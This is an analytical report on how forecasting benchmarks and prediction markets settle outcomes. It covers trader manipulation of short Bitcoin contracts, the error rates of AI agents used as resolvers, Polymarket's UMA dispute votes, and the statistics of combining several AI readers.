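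**A plausibility check** needs no second source. A program could have flagged a rise of 5°C in twelve minutes on an evening when the temperature was already falling. It should not reject such a reading automatically, since real weather can change abruptly. The check would also miss smaller alterations, and a few tenths of a degree can change the answer when the day's high is just below the boundary between two brackets.

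The market price offers another warning that would have worked in both cities. Suppose an event has a 0.3 percent chance, and the source falsely reports one event in every thousand cases where none occurred. When the source reports that the event happened, the probability that it really did is

0.003 / (0.003 + 0.997 × 0.001) = 0.75

So one in four of these reports is false. For an event with a 50 percent chance, only one "yes" report in a thousand from the same source would be false. Checking reports of very unlikely events is therefore worth a reviewer's time, even though most of them will be true and the winners will have to wait.

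A benchmark's maintainers can apply the same test by reviewing labels that contradict nearly all of its forecasters. But if they review only those labels, they will correct errors that lower confident forecasters' scores and miss errors that raise them, such as when the source fails to record an unexpected event. They also need to check a random sample of labels that look right.

### When traders move the real price

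These safeguards all check for a difference between what the source reports and what actually happened. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies contracts that people can manipulate without creating such a difference. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price ends the five minutes at or above where it started. A trader who holds the contract can push the price across the starting price by buying or selling Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds.

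The contract already combined many sources by using a price from Chainlink, a service that supplies outside data to programs on blockchains. Several data firms each calculate an average price across many exchanges, giving more weight to larger trades. Independent operators each take the median of those averages, and Chainlink publishes the median of the operators' figures. This protects against one exchange reporting a false price. But if someone pushes up the real price on Binance, the largest exchange, other traders quickly buy Bitcoin wherever it is still cheaper, which raises the price on other exchanges too.

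Comparing Chainlink with Binance would have caused false alarms too. The two prices were typically about 0.025 percent apart, but they fell on the same side of the line as the official result only about 85 percent of the time. Many of these contracts are decided by tiny price changes, and the median movement over five minutes was 0.066 percent.

Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance before any of Polymarket's Chainlink-based Bitcoin contracts existed with trading from 12 February to 8 April 2026, after the five-minute version had launched. They measured net order flow, the dollar value of aggressive buying minus that of aggressive selling. Net flow in the final ten seconds of each five-minute period rose by about 50 percent relative to the rest of the period. The increase was concentrated in contracts that were still close to even odds ten seconds before the end, where final net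 flow relative to earlier flow was about 3.9 times as large as in the others. About a quarter of the final price movement in the close contracts reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others.

To find the most likely cases of manipulation, they divided each period's net flow in the last ten seconds by its typical flow in the earlier ten-second intervals. They labeled the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 periods, as manipulated. This measure does not use the result of the bet. When Polymarket gave one side at least a 90 percent chance and the late trading went against it, that side lost 34 percent of the time. In periods without unusual late trading, sides with at least a 90 percent chance lost 1 percent of the time.

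If manipulation caused all of that difference, and likewise for contracts with less certain favorites, late trading would have overturned about 280 outcomes, or 1.8 percent of the total. That is probably an overestimate, because genuine news that makes people buy Bitcoin at the last moment would also produce heavy trading and an upset, and the comparison group includes late trading in both directions. If the price movement had all been an artificial push, it also should have reversed within the next few seconds, but most of it did not.

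The profit estimate has a similar problem. Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts that had traded in at least five of the manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 in them. Together these accounts made $8.2 million in those periods and roughly broke even in the others. But choosing accounts because they made money guarantees that the group will look profitable, and some may have been lucky. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they identified these traders by their profits and did not observe their intentions.

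Sources even disagree about the size of the profits. Singapore Management University, where Yu works, describes a transfer of roughly $1.28 million. Unchained had reported $8.2 million in July, and the paper's November version gives the same number. An automated resolver looking for the paper's own estimate would record the wrong answer if it relied on the university's page instead of the paper.

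### Changing what the contract measures

A change in Polymarket's rules provided better evidence. On 7 August 2026 it replaced the price at a single moment with an average over time. From 14 August that average covered 60 seconds for the five-minute contract, so pushing the price during the last ten seconds had a sixth of its former effect. Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with the 79 days from 14 August. The table shows how often the less likely side won.

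| Chance Polymarket gave the favorite | Single price: heavy late trading against favorite | Single price: other periods | 60-second average: heavy late trading against favorite | 60-second average: other periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 66.3% | 40.4% | 23.5% | 46.3% |
| 60–70% | 58.8% | 32.2% | 16.0% | 32.9% |
| 70–80% | 49.4% | 18.5% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| 80–90% | 49.2% | 10.2% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
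| 90–100% | 27.1% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

Late trading no longer helped the less likely side. This alone does not prove that the earlier upsets were manipulation, because averaging also reduces the effect of genuine last-second news. The change in trading is more convincing. Until the switch, the final burst on Binance was concentrated in the closest contracts, and then that concentration disappeared. There is no reason a rule change at Polymarket would stop genuine Bitcoin news from arriving in the last ten seconds of close contracts.

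The 921 accounts that met the same profit test before the switch had made $7.4 million in manipulated periods, but they made $8,000 afterward. Some of that drop would be expected even without the new rule, since past winners include lucky ones, and only 323 of the accounts were still trading. Dai and colleagues also found little evidence that traders had begun spreading their pushes over the full minute.

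A longer contract seems to help too. The fifteen-minute version also settled on a single price when it launched, but final net flow rose by only about 7 percent, with no detectable effect on the price. Bitcoin has more time to move away from its starting price over fifteen minutes, so a small push is less likely to decide the result. In a quarter of the five-minute periods, the price finished within about 0.029 percent of where it began. If price changes are random, the spread of outcomes grows with the square root of time, so roughly 15 percent of fifteen-minute periods would finish that close. That reduction is modest, so the contract's length may not be the whole explanation.

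Averaging changes the question, as a median of weather stations does, because the contract no longer depends on Bitcoin's price at the moment it ends. But it also means someone has to sustain an alteration for longer to profit from it. Averaging would have helped in Paris too. If the reading on 15 April fell as quickly as it had risen, the spike raised that hour's average by about 1°C, to about 17.9°C. Afternoon temperatures would probably still have settled a contract on the day's highest hourly average.

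## 1,499 forecasting questions resolved by AI agents

Nobody has a reason to alter the source for most benchmark questions, but the resolver still has to find the right page and read it correctly. Bosse and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong when AI agents both write the questions and record the answers.

### Choosing questions that an agent can resolve

The project started from 2,500 short texts. About 2,000 were news articles from around the world, and the other 500 were revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. Agents with web search read these texts and proposed 14,073 rough questions. In earlier trials without web search, models had invented resolution sources and asked whether a space mission would fly in 2025 when it had already been delayed to 2026.

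Another agent then rewrote each question with exact definitions, a time zone and a source that would settle it by 31 December 2025. It was advised to use publications that come out on a schedule and to avoid one-off reports that might never appear.

Four more agents reviewed each question. The first judged whether it was worth forecasting, the second judged whether its wording was clear, and the third made a quick forecast to identify trivial questions. The fourth judged whether an AI agent could resolve it. This agent had to open the source, report the figure it currently showed, and check that any table or column named in the question existed. It also had to judge whether the source would almost certainly still be there at the deadline and whether a person could find the answer within ten minutes. A question was kept only if the fourth agent was more than 95 percent confident that a similar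 agent could resolve it and the first two both gave it their top rating. After Bosse and colleagues removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine.

The filter kept questions whose sources an agent could apparently reach, so agents would probably have a higher error rate on unfiltered questions. The filter also let some bad questions through. Outside experts rated 149 of the questions and rejected 12 (8.1 percent) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and unlikely to resolve successfully.

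### Three readers and a tiebreaker

The agents resolved the questions between 15 and 22 January 2026, about two weeks after the last deadline. Two of the three Gemini 3 Pro agents had the same prompt. All three agreed on 1,368 questions. On the other 131, the Claude Opus 4.5 agent agreed with the Gemini majority 74 percent of the time and overrode it on the rest, roughly 34 questions. The final labels were 436 "yes", 1,058 "no" and 5 annulments.

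Giving one of the three agents a different prompt probably exposed about 26 more doubtful questions than giving all three the same prompt would have. The two agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, and the third agent alone gave a different answer on another 61, for a total of 131 disputes. If all three had used the same prompt and each pair had still disagreed on 70 questions, there would have been about 105 disputes, because each dispute produces two disagreeing pairs. But all three agents ran on the same model, so a systematic error in that model could produce three identical wrong answers, and the question would never be sent to Opus.

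The Gemini agents alone would have annulled no questions, and all five annulments came from Opus. So whenever the Gemini agents agreed, even a question with no usable source would get a "yes" or "no". Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's tendency to accept the snippets in Google's search results without checking whether the question allowed those sources. The prompt may also have contributed. The published version asks for "True" or "False" and mentions annulment only as something a losing bettor might argue for and as a possible weakness in the agent's own argument.

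### How four errors became 4.9 percent

To check the labels, an expert forecaster resolved 100 randomly chosen questions with help from AI tools. Each question took 13 minutes on average, and the hardest took up to 55. At that pace, resolving all 1,499 would take about 325 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work.

The automated system made four errors. It answered "yes" to one question that should have been "no", answered "no" to one that should have been "yes", and answered two that it should have annulled. The expert annulled three questions in all, and the system annulled only one of them. The government shutdown had halted data collection for one of the three, and the allowed sources for the other two did not publish the required data.

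Four errors in 100 is 4 percent, but Bosse and colleagues report 4.9 percent because they used a Bayesian estimate. It starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. If the true rate is *e*, the probability of seeing four errors in 100 is proportional to

*e*⁴(1 − *e*)⁹⁶

The estimate is the average of all possible rates, weighted by this probability:

(4 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 0.049

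This has the same effect as adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct answer to the sample. The most likely error rate is still 4 percent. The middle 95 percent of the weighted range runs from 1.6 to 9.8 percent, so about 24 to 147 of the 1,499 labels could be wrong.

The headline rate combines two kinds of error. If we count only wrong answers to the 97 questions that had a correct answer, the same method gives (2 + 1) / (97 + 2), or 3.0 percent, with an interval from about 0.6 to 7.2 percent.

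Missed annulments look like the more systematic problem. Three annulments in 100 give an estimated rate of 3.9 percent (interval: 1.1 to 8.4 percent), or about 58 questions in the full set. The system annulled five, but even at the bottom of the interval it should have annulled about 16.

A missed annulment can also produce a label that looks reasonable. One question was whether US customs would report seizing at least 800 pounds of fentanyl in November 2025. If customs had published no figure, an agent told to be extremely literal could have answered "no", because customs had not reported 800 pounds. That label would have rewarded forecasters who expected small seizures, even though the amount seized was unknown.

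GPT-4o, an older model, did worse on different questions. Researchers at Chainlink Labs found that it resolved 89.3 percent of 1,660 Polymarket markets correctly, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Better models probably explain some of the difference, but the filter had also removed many hard-to-resolve questions from the newer test.

### How the agents went wrong

One question was whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five people or organizations linked to Venezuela to its main sanctions list under either of two executive orders. A resolver has to search the office's database to answer it. The Gemini agents found no news of such additions and got the question wrong.

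Bosse and colleagues found that most current agents have trouble extracting particular figures from long PDFs and using pages that require filling in a form, using a search bar or clicking to load more content. The agents can usually find the same information elsewhere, though they sometimes misread those secondary accounts.

How much an unsuccessful search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose an event has a 30 percent chance of happening. If a search would find a report of it 99 percent of the time, then finding nothing lowers the probability that it happened to

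0.3 × 0.01 / (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7) = 0.004

or 0.4 percent. If a search would find a report only half the time, the probability is still 18 percent, so an agent that answers "no" will be wrong more than one time in six. Bosse and colleagues give the example of a US attack on Greenland, which everyone would hear about. By contrast, few outlets would report that Italy or the European Union had published a tender for the East African extension of a project called Blue-Raman.

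Mistakes of this kind bias the labels toward "no", and adding more questions does not remove that bias. The human check found one wrong answer in each direction, too few to show whether the labels are biased.

Another question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any new grants from a road safety program on its website between 15 October and 31 December. Gemini opened the page in January, saw a "last updated" date within that period, and gave an answer. But that date doesn't show what the edit changed. Depending on its prompt, Opus either recognized that it could not verify the answer or found copies of the page from the right period in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, a summary from FutureSearch, where Bosse and colleagues work, also cites this difference between the models as evidence that the choice of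 model matters.

Opus, the more careful model, resolved only the questions the less careful models disagreed on. Having it also resolve a random sample of the 1,368 unanimous questions would have shown how many errors this design missed.

### Errors that the human check could not find

The expert also relied on published sources. If the CDC's measles count had been wrong, the expert and the agents would have read the same wrong number and recorded the same label. The 4.9 percent therefore measures reader errors and missing sources, and is weak evidence of how often the sources were false. Measuring that would require better evidence than the named source, such as the original deeds that Smith and colleagues looked up to test a county's records of house sales.

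A false source would not make every label wrong. Suppose Poland falsely announced that it had shot down a Russian drone in its airspace. For the question in the set on whether Poland or Romania would officially confirm an incursion, "yes" would still be right, because the announcement would itself be a confirmation. But it would not make "yes" right for the question on whether a NATO member's military would shoot down a Russian drone over NATO territory.

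The expert could also have made mistakes, and because only one person checked, there is no way to estimate how many. The expert used AI tools, so some of those mistakes might match the agents'.

Bosse and colleagues also do not say how many of the four errors were on questions where the Gemini agents had agreed. That number would help decide which questions people should review. A person could review all 131 disputed questions in about 28 hours, but would miss every error on which the agents agreed.

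### Could wrong labels explain the gaps between models?

Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.134, followed by GPT-5 at 0.149 and GPT-5 Mini at 0.155. To test whether this order depended on the choice of questions, Bosse and colleagues drew 10,000 new sets at random from the same questions, allowing repeats. Gemini 3 Pro came first in every set, and GPT-5 came second in 99.1 percent of them. But every set used the same labels, so the test could not show how wrong labels had affected the ranking.

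A wrong label changes the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores on that question by twice the difference between their forecasts. Suppose one forecasts 20 percent and the other 35 percent. If the label is "no", they score 0.04 and 0.1225, so the first is ahead by 0.0825. If the label is "yes", they score 0.64 and 0.4225, so the first is behind by 0.2175. The change is 0.30, twice the 0.15 difference between their forecasts.

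The table uses this to estimate how many wrong labels it would take to create each gap if the two models' forecasts were 15 percentage points apart on every mislabeled question and every wrong label favored the leader.

| Leader and runner-up | Gap in Brier score | Wrong labels needed to create it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 | 0.015 | 75 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini | 0.006 | 30 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.010 | 50 |
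| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.014 | 70 |

An error rate of 4.9 percent implies about 73 wrong labels. If these errors helped each model equally often, they would typically change a gap by only about 0.002, which is too little to erase any of the four gaps. Random errors also tend to shrink gaps, as the label-noise formula shows, so the true gaps may be slightly wider.

Errors that favor one model are a bigger problem. About 30 of them could account for GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 Mini, so that lead is the least secure. Even if all 73 estimated errors favored Gemini 3 Pro, they would not quite account for its lead. But half as many errors would be enough if the forecasts were 30 points apart on the mislabeled questions.

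Gemini 3 Pro's score is a particular concern because the model was both the top forecaster and the main resolver. If it underestimates how often obscure events happen, it may give them low probabilities when forecasting and then fail to find them when resolving. Its mistakes as a resolver would then improve its score as a forecaster. Nothing in the results shows that this happened, and Gemini's lead is large enough that this probably wouldn't explain all of it. Scoring the same forecasts against labels from another company's model would be a straightforward test.

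Missed events could also make every model's forecasts look too high on average. The models' average forecasts ranged from 37 to 42 percent, but only 29 percent of the questions resolved "yes". Even if all 73 estimated errors were missed events, the true share would still be 34 percent, so the models probably did overestimate how often things would happen.

### How Metaculus resolves questions

At Metaculus, only administrators can resolve public questions. The platform has had a policy of rejecting questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough. That is close to the 13 minutes the expert needed on average for the AI-written questions. For the most important questions, Metaculus can appoint a person or group, called a Resolution Council, to decide the answer.

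Metaculus has historically annulled about 8 percent of its questions, compared with 3.9 percent for Bosse and colleagues. This difference supports their method less strongly than they say, because the interval around 3.9 percent extends to 8.4 percent and so includes the Metaculus rate. Their questions also ran for about three months at most, while some on Metaculus run for years, which gives a source more time to disappear or change its methods.

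Annulment rates also depend on policy. Because Metaculus replaces inadequate sources, it keeps some questions that a stricter resolver would annul. A low rate can also mean that the resolver misses questions it should annul, so the automated system's 0.3 percent isn't necessarily better than the expert's 3 percent.

Metaculus also warns in its guidance that a question favors "no" if showing that the event happened would take substantial research. It sometimes accepts such questions, as long as they have a clear way to resolve either "yes" or "no". An automated resolver needs a similar rule about which records it must search before it can answer "no".

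Metaculus can change an answer if it later finds that the resolution was wrong given the information available at the time. This clearly covers an administrator who misread a page, but it may not cover a source that everyone read correctly and that later turned out to be false. Forecasters who report an error after a question closes need stronger evidence if nobody raised the issue while the question was open.

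Under its competition rules, Metaculus generally does not change announced prizes and placements after an answer is corrected, although it can choose to award extra prizes.

The 8 percent is the share of questions that were unusable, and it does not measure how often Metaculus gives a wrong "yes" or "no". Comparing human and AI resolvers properly would require checking a random sample of resolutions from both against the same evidence.

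### Collecting answers from chosen websites

Other benchmarks avoid much of the searching by choosing the source first and writing the question around it. In *FutureX*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark that asks about 500 new questions a week. They collected 2,008 websites, used AI models to narrow them to 636, and picked 195 by hand. For most sites, a model wrote question templates and checked that it could retrieve an answer, and a person chose the final template. One template asks which car will hold a given rank on a Chinese car review site on a given date.

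FutureX visits each site up to four times on the day an answer is due, because sites update at different hours and some visits fail. If it still has no answer, it tries again on later days. An AI model then extracts the answer from the page. The model is also given the question and the date, since a page may show results for several days. Zeng and colleagues manually reviewed the wrong or missing answers they found and wrote special prompts to prevent more. They also removed sites that their software could no longer read.

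Zeng and colleagues report that the system successfully acquires answers more than 97 percent of the time, whereas the FutureWorld training system found answers on schedule for only about 64 percent of its questions. Unlike the 4.9 percent error rate, the 97 percent rate does not measure accuracy, since a system that always copied yesterday's figure could also acquire an answer every time. Zeng and colleagues do not report checking a random sample of the acquired answers.

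Small errors in an answer can matter more in FutureX than in a yes-or-no benchmark. For questions that ask for a number, the score is

1 − ((answer − forecast) / σ)²

with a minimum of zero, where σ is the standard deviation of the figure over the previous seven days. If the recorded answer is off by half of σ, a perfect forecast scores 0.75 instead of 1. If it is off by σ, the perfect forecast scores zero. For a top-ten list, a recorded answer with two names in the wrong order reduces a perfect forecast's score to 0.8.

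*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) presents FABench, a benchmark that asks models to forecast from a past date, 1 July 2026, using only information published before it. The events have since happened, so nobody has to wait for the answers. AI agents wrote 292 candidate questions, and Wang and colleagues kept 254 after discarding 31 and leaving 7 unresolved. They added 33 questions from Polymarket.

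For the agent-written questions, they use the first official release from the named source and store its web address, a quotation and the steps leading to the answer. They also read numerical results twice, which can catch a misread digit but not a wrong digit in the release. For the Polymarket questions, they accept the market's ruling. They do not report an error rate for either kind of question.

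Wang and colleagues found Polymarket contracts on the same events as 21 of their questions, but only two of the contracts had the same resolution rule. The other 19 used a different source or treated postponements differently. For example, one FABench question asks whether the Seattle Seahawks will beat the New England Patriots on 9 September, and it stays unresolved if the game is postponed beyond that day. A contract that waited for the rescheduled game would still resolve. FABench compares AI models with market prices on 54 questions, including these 19, so on about a third of them the traders were forecasting a slightly different question.

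FABench has only 287 questions, so each label matters more. With full access to the search tools, GPT-6 Astra had the best Brier score, about 0.173, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came second with about 0.176. If the two models' forecasts were 15 percentage points apart on the mislabeled questions, three or four wrong labels in GPT-6 Astra's favor would be enough to create the gap between their scores. An error rate of 4.9 percent would mean about 14 wrong labels. Wang and colleagues describe the top five models as a leading group, which is safer than relying on their exact order.

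## AI resolvers and disputed outcomes on Kalshi and Polymarket

People make most of the prediction-market rulings that forecasting benchmarks reuse. At Kalshi these people are employees, and at Polymarket they can be anyone who puts up a deposit or owns the required tokens. Researchers have tested whether AI models could make these rulings instead, but they counted a model's answer as correct when it matched the exchange's ruling.

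### Staff at one exchange, token holders at the other

At Kalshi, an operations team checks each outcome against the sources named in the contract, such as government statistics or league results. An Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases, according to Kota. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) adds that Kalshi handles disputes itself, under rules it has filed with a federal regulator. Responsibility for mistakes is therefore clear, but traders depend on one company's judgment.

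Polymarket leaves most outcomes to UMA (Universal Market Access), a system that runs on a blockchain. Polymarket describes the steps in its documentation:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by depositing a bond, typically $750. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses it.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the outcome becomes final.
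3. A challenge starts a second round, with a new proposal that people can also challenge.
4. A second challenge sends the question to a vote of people who own UMA's tokens. They debate the evidence for one or two days and then vote for about two more.

A disputed market takes four to six days to resolve. Polymarket's contracts on whether a price will go up or down skip this process and settle automatically on Chainlink's average price.

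According to Kota, about 1.5 percent of proposals are disputed, so most outcomes become final because nobody objected within two hours, which is weak evidence that they are right. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* discusses an Astros-Dodgers baseball market that settled wrongly, and notes that the system assumes someone is available to dispute a wrong proposal.

When a question does reach a vote, each token counts as one vote, so large holders have more say. UMA rewards voters who side with the winning outcome and penalizes the others (Cross, *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*). This encourages honest voting if voters expect each other to vote for the truth. But a voter who is 90 percent sure the true answer is "yes" and 80 percent sure the vote will come out "no" is more likely to earn the reward by voting "no". That voter is predicting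 the label, as a forecaster does under a proper scoring rule.

A few large holders can make the result easy to predict. A Wall Street Journal analysis, summarized in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, found that the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power in most disputes. At least 60 percent of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one in five disputes, at least one voter had bet on the outcome. Outlook Money reports that nine wallets cast roughly half of all votes over three years.

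According to Cross, those nine voters have almost always voted together and on the winning side. This does not prove they coordinate, because honest voters would also agree on easy questions. But if they do coordinate, counting them as nine opinions is as misleading as counting nine copies of one website as nine sources.

Votes are also becoming more common. Token holders settled 230 contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, Outlook Money reports. Polymarket and the team behind UMA had planned to improve or replace the process, but Cross reports that the project is on hold. In July, a lawsuit alleged that the process is open to manipulation, according to *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026). Polymarket was still using the process in December, when two challenges sent a contract about wallets attributed to Bitcoin's inventor to final review (EconoTimes,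 *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*, 2026).

### Proof that arrived a day late

The company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, holds more than 840,000 bitcoin and had not sold any since 2022. Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether the company would sell any by a given date, including one with a deadline of 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday, 31 May 2026. The rules listed information from the company and blockchain data as the main sources, with a consensus of credible reporting as the backup.

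On Monday, 1 June, Strategy told the US securities regulator that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million, as The Block's *Michael Saylor's Strategy sells 32 bitcoin for $2.5 million* (2026) reports. The contract was still open for trading. Galaxy (2026), a financial firm, reports that the price of "Yes" then rose from 10 cents to about 80, and that one trader bought around 700,000 shares at about 76 cents each. By Galaxy's account, Polymarket added a note to the rules at 1 p.m.: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price fell below one cent within seconds.

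Traders challenged both of the "No" proposals that followed. In the final vote, 98.6 percent of the voting power supported "No", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The contracts with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December had already settled "Yes" without a dispute. Anyone who used these labels as a historical record would wrongly conclude that the company first sold in June.

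Galaxy calls the note a retroactive rule change, because the original wording required a sale by the deadline but not an announcement. Galaxy owned "Yes" shares and lost money on the ruling, but its reading fits the text. Polymarket's documentation also forbids notes that change a question's fundamental intent.

The argument for "No" is that nothing had confirmed a sale by the time the period ended. A market needs a deadline for evidence, since it can't reopen every time someone finds an old document, but that deadline can be later than the one for the event. The rule could have counted any sale made by 31 May and disclosed by, say, 15 June, though even one extra day would have been enough here.

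Requiring confirmation by the deadline also changes the probability traders are estimating. Suppose a company has a 20 percent chance of making one sale during a four-week period, is equally likely to make it in any week, and reports any sale the following Monday. A sale in the last week would be reported after the deadline, so the chance of a "Yes" under the confirmation rule is only 15 percent.

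After the filing, traders still valued "Yes" at about 80 cents even though the sale was no longer in doubt, so much of the missing 20 cents must have reflected doubt about the ruling. Some alleged that insiders sold to people who had read the news and then changed the rule, but this remains unproven.

Checking more sources would not have changed this outcome, because nobody disputed that the sale had taken place. It also would not have settled the $345 million market on a peace deal with Iran. Traders in that market argued over whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Only better wording could have fixed that rule error. More evidence could have helped with a contract on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei was "out" as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February. Traders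 were arguing about the timing of an attack, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026).

A contract can also be written so that its outcome depends on when a source confirms an event, even if the confirmation comes late. *When prediction markets fail*, an essay by the political economist Andrew Hall published by a16z crypto, describes a contract on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end. The outcome depended on the date a federal agency's website showed the shutdown as over. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency updated its site on the 13th, so traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost. Their complaint is weaker than that of traders who held "Yes" in the Strategy market, because they could have read the rule before betting.

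### Three AI readers with the same evidence

Kota tested whether AI models could make such rulings. The test used 1,189 KalshiBench questions from markets that had closed since May 2025, 59 percent of which Kalshi had settled "No". For each question, a search engine collected up to ten sources published no later than one day after the resolution date. Three models received the same evidence, and each had to answer "yes" or "no", explain its reasoning and state its confidence.

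Two of the models were DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The third is uncertain because the paper's text lists GPT-5 Nano, but its tables list GPT-4o. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well either model resolves questions.

| Method | Answers matching Kalshi's ruling |
|---|---|
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek V3 alone | 82.42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 81.24% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
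| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 83.43% |
| Answer after debate | 76.11% |

The weighted vote beat DeepSeek by one percentage point, or 12 questions. Kota calls this improvement statistically significant, but the significance tests compare the votes only with each other and with the debate, not with DeepSeek. Many of the 1,189 questions are also related, since they come from 703 markets, 486 of which supplied two questions each. When only one question per market is counted, the independent-voting system was right 81.9 percent of the time (95 percent interval, 78.9 to 84.6 percent).

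If each model is right about 82 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the earlier formula for a majority vote of three gives

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.551 + 0.363 = 0.914

If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have reached about 91 percent. The actual vote gained almost nothing because the models tended to be wrong about the same questions.

To measure the overlap, Kota marked each wrong answer 1 and each right answer 0, then correlated the marks for each pair of models. A correlation of 0 would mean that the two models' errors were unrelated, and 1 would mean that both erred on exactly the same questions. The correlations were 0.53 for the OpenAI model and Llama, 0.58 for the OpenAI model and DeepSeek, and 0.69 for DeepSeek and Llama.

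If two models have error rates *a* and *b* and their errors have correlation *r*, the share of questions that both get wrong is

*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

DeepSeek's error rate (*a*) is 0.176, Llama's (*b*) is 0.188, and the correlation between their errors (*r*) is 0.689. Both models are therefore wrong together on 13.5 percent of questions, compared with 3.3 percent if their errors were independent. Llama is also wrong on 77 percent of the questions that DeepSeek gets wrong.

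The effect was even larger for unanimous answers. All three models agreed on 978 questions, and 88.34 percent of those answers matched Kalshi's. The other 114 were unanimous errors, compared with about seven expected if the models had erred independently.

Kota's experiment tests cross-reader voting. All three models read the same packet, so the experiment doesn't show whether checking several sources makes a ruling more reliable. A packet could contain several sources for a model to compare, but Kota did not vary their number or origin. A test of cross-source verification would compare rulings on the same questions made from one source and from several independent ones. As related future work, Kota suggests planting false documents in the packets and measuring how much accuracy falls.

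### How the models went wrong

Kota's examples show why a vote could not correct many of the errors. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources in the packet mentioned him, which Kota calls a retrieval failure. All three models answered "no" because his name was missing from the lists of hosts.

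In another case, the models had to decide whether the S&P 500 stock index had risen above 6699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. It had, but the packet contained only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models correctly reasoned that a forecast does not prove that something happened, but wrongly took the lack of later data as proof that the index had not risen above that level. Kota classes this as an error about time. A query to a database of share prices would have answered the question without any reasoning.

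Kota gives two more examples of the models misreading the material they had. One question was whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album. One model took the question to be about a performer named Star, and the other two claimed that the word was not in the sources. Kota calls these errors hallucinations.

Kota calls the last example shared bias. The question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes. The models found estimates that added up to about $825 billion, but answered "no" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. This looks at least as much like a retrieval failure, since the packet lacked that confirmation.

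In all four examples, the models unanimously answered "no" when the label was "yes". Four selected examples can't show how common this is, and Kota does not count the errors of each type. But the examples fit the problem that Bosse and colleagues found with the Venezuelan sanctions question, where agents took an unsuccessful search as evidence that nothing had happened.

Kota's fifth type of failure is an error that spreads through persuasion. In the debate version, each model answered, read the other two models' reasoning, and could then change its answer. According to Kota, the drop to 76 percent occurred because models gave up correct answers after reading confident but wrong reasoning from others.

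The numbers do not support this explanation. The models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers, abandoning 45 correct ones and correcting 43 wrong ones. Undoing those changes shows that before the debate, the OpenAI model was about 75 percent accurate and the others about 76 percent each. The same models were 81 to 82 percent accurate when they voted without debating, so most of the drop had happened before any model read another's argument.

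The two versions used different prompts for the first answer. The debate prompt told the models to decide "based only on the evidence provided" and asked for more detailed reasoning. These differences may have made the models less likely to answer "yes", but the published results do not show whether they did. A fair test of debate would start both versions from the same first answers.

### Deciding which answers a person should check

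Disagreement between the models was still a useful warning. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.82 percent of the time. Kota proposes accepting an answer automatically if all three models agree and their average confidence is high, and otherwise sending the question to a person. The cutoff for high confidence is 0.91, the median across all the questions.

The rule accepts answers to 563 questions, 47 percent of the total, and 97.87 percent of those answers match Kalshi's ruling. The table compares this with two simpler policies. The last column assumes the person always finds the right answer.

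| Questions that go to a person | Number to check | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers left | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 203 | 82.9% |
| Split votes | 211 | 89 | 114 | 90.4% |
| Split votes and unanimous answers with lower confidence | 626 | 191 | 12 | 99.0% |

Checking only the split votes would miss more than half of the errors. The models' stated confidence helps find the rest, because it separates unanimous answers that are nearly always right from those that are right only 75 percent of the time. It adds almost no information when the models disagree.

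The rule is promising, but it may be less accurate on new questions because Kota chose the cutoff and measured the result on the same questions. Even without that problem, 12 errors in 563 answers are compatible with a true error rate of about 1.2 to 3.7 percent. The cutoff would also need to be retested whenever a developer replaced one of the models, since another model might report 95 percent confidence much more readily.

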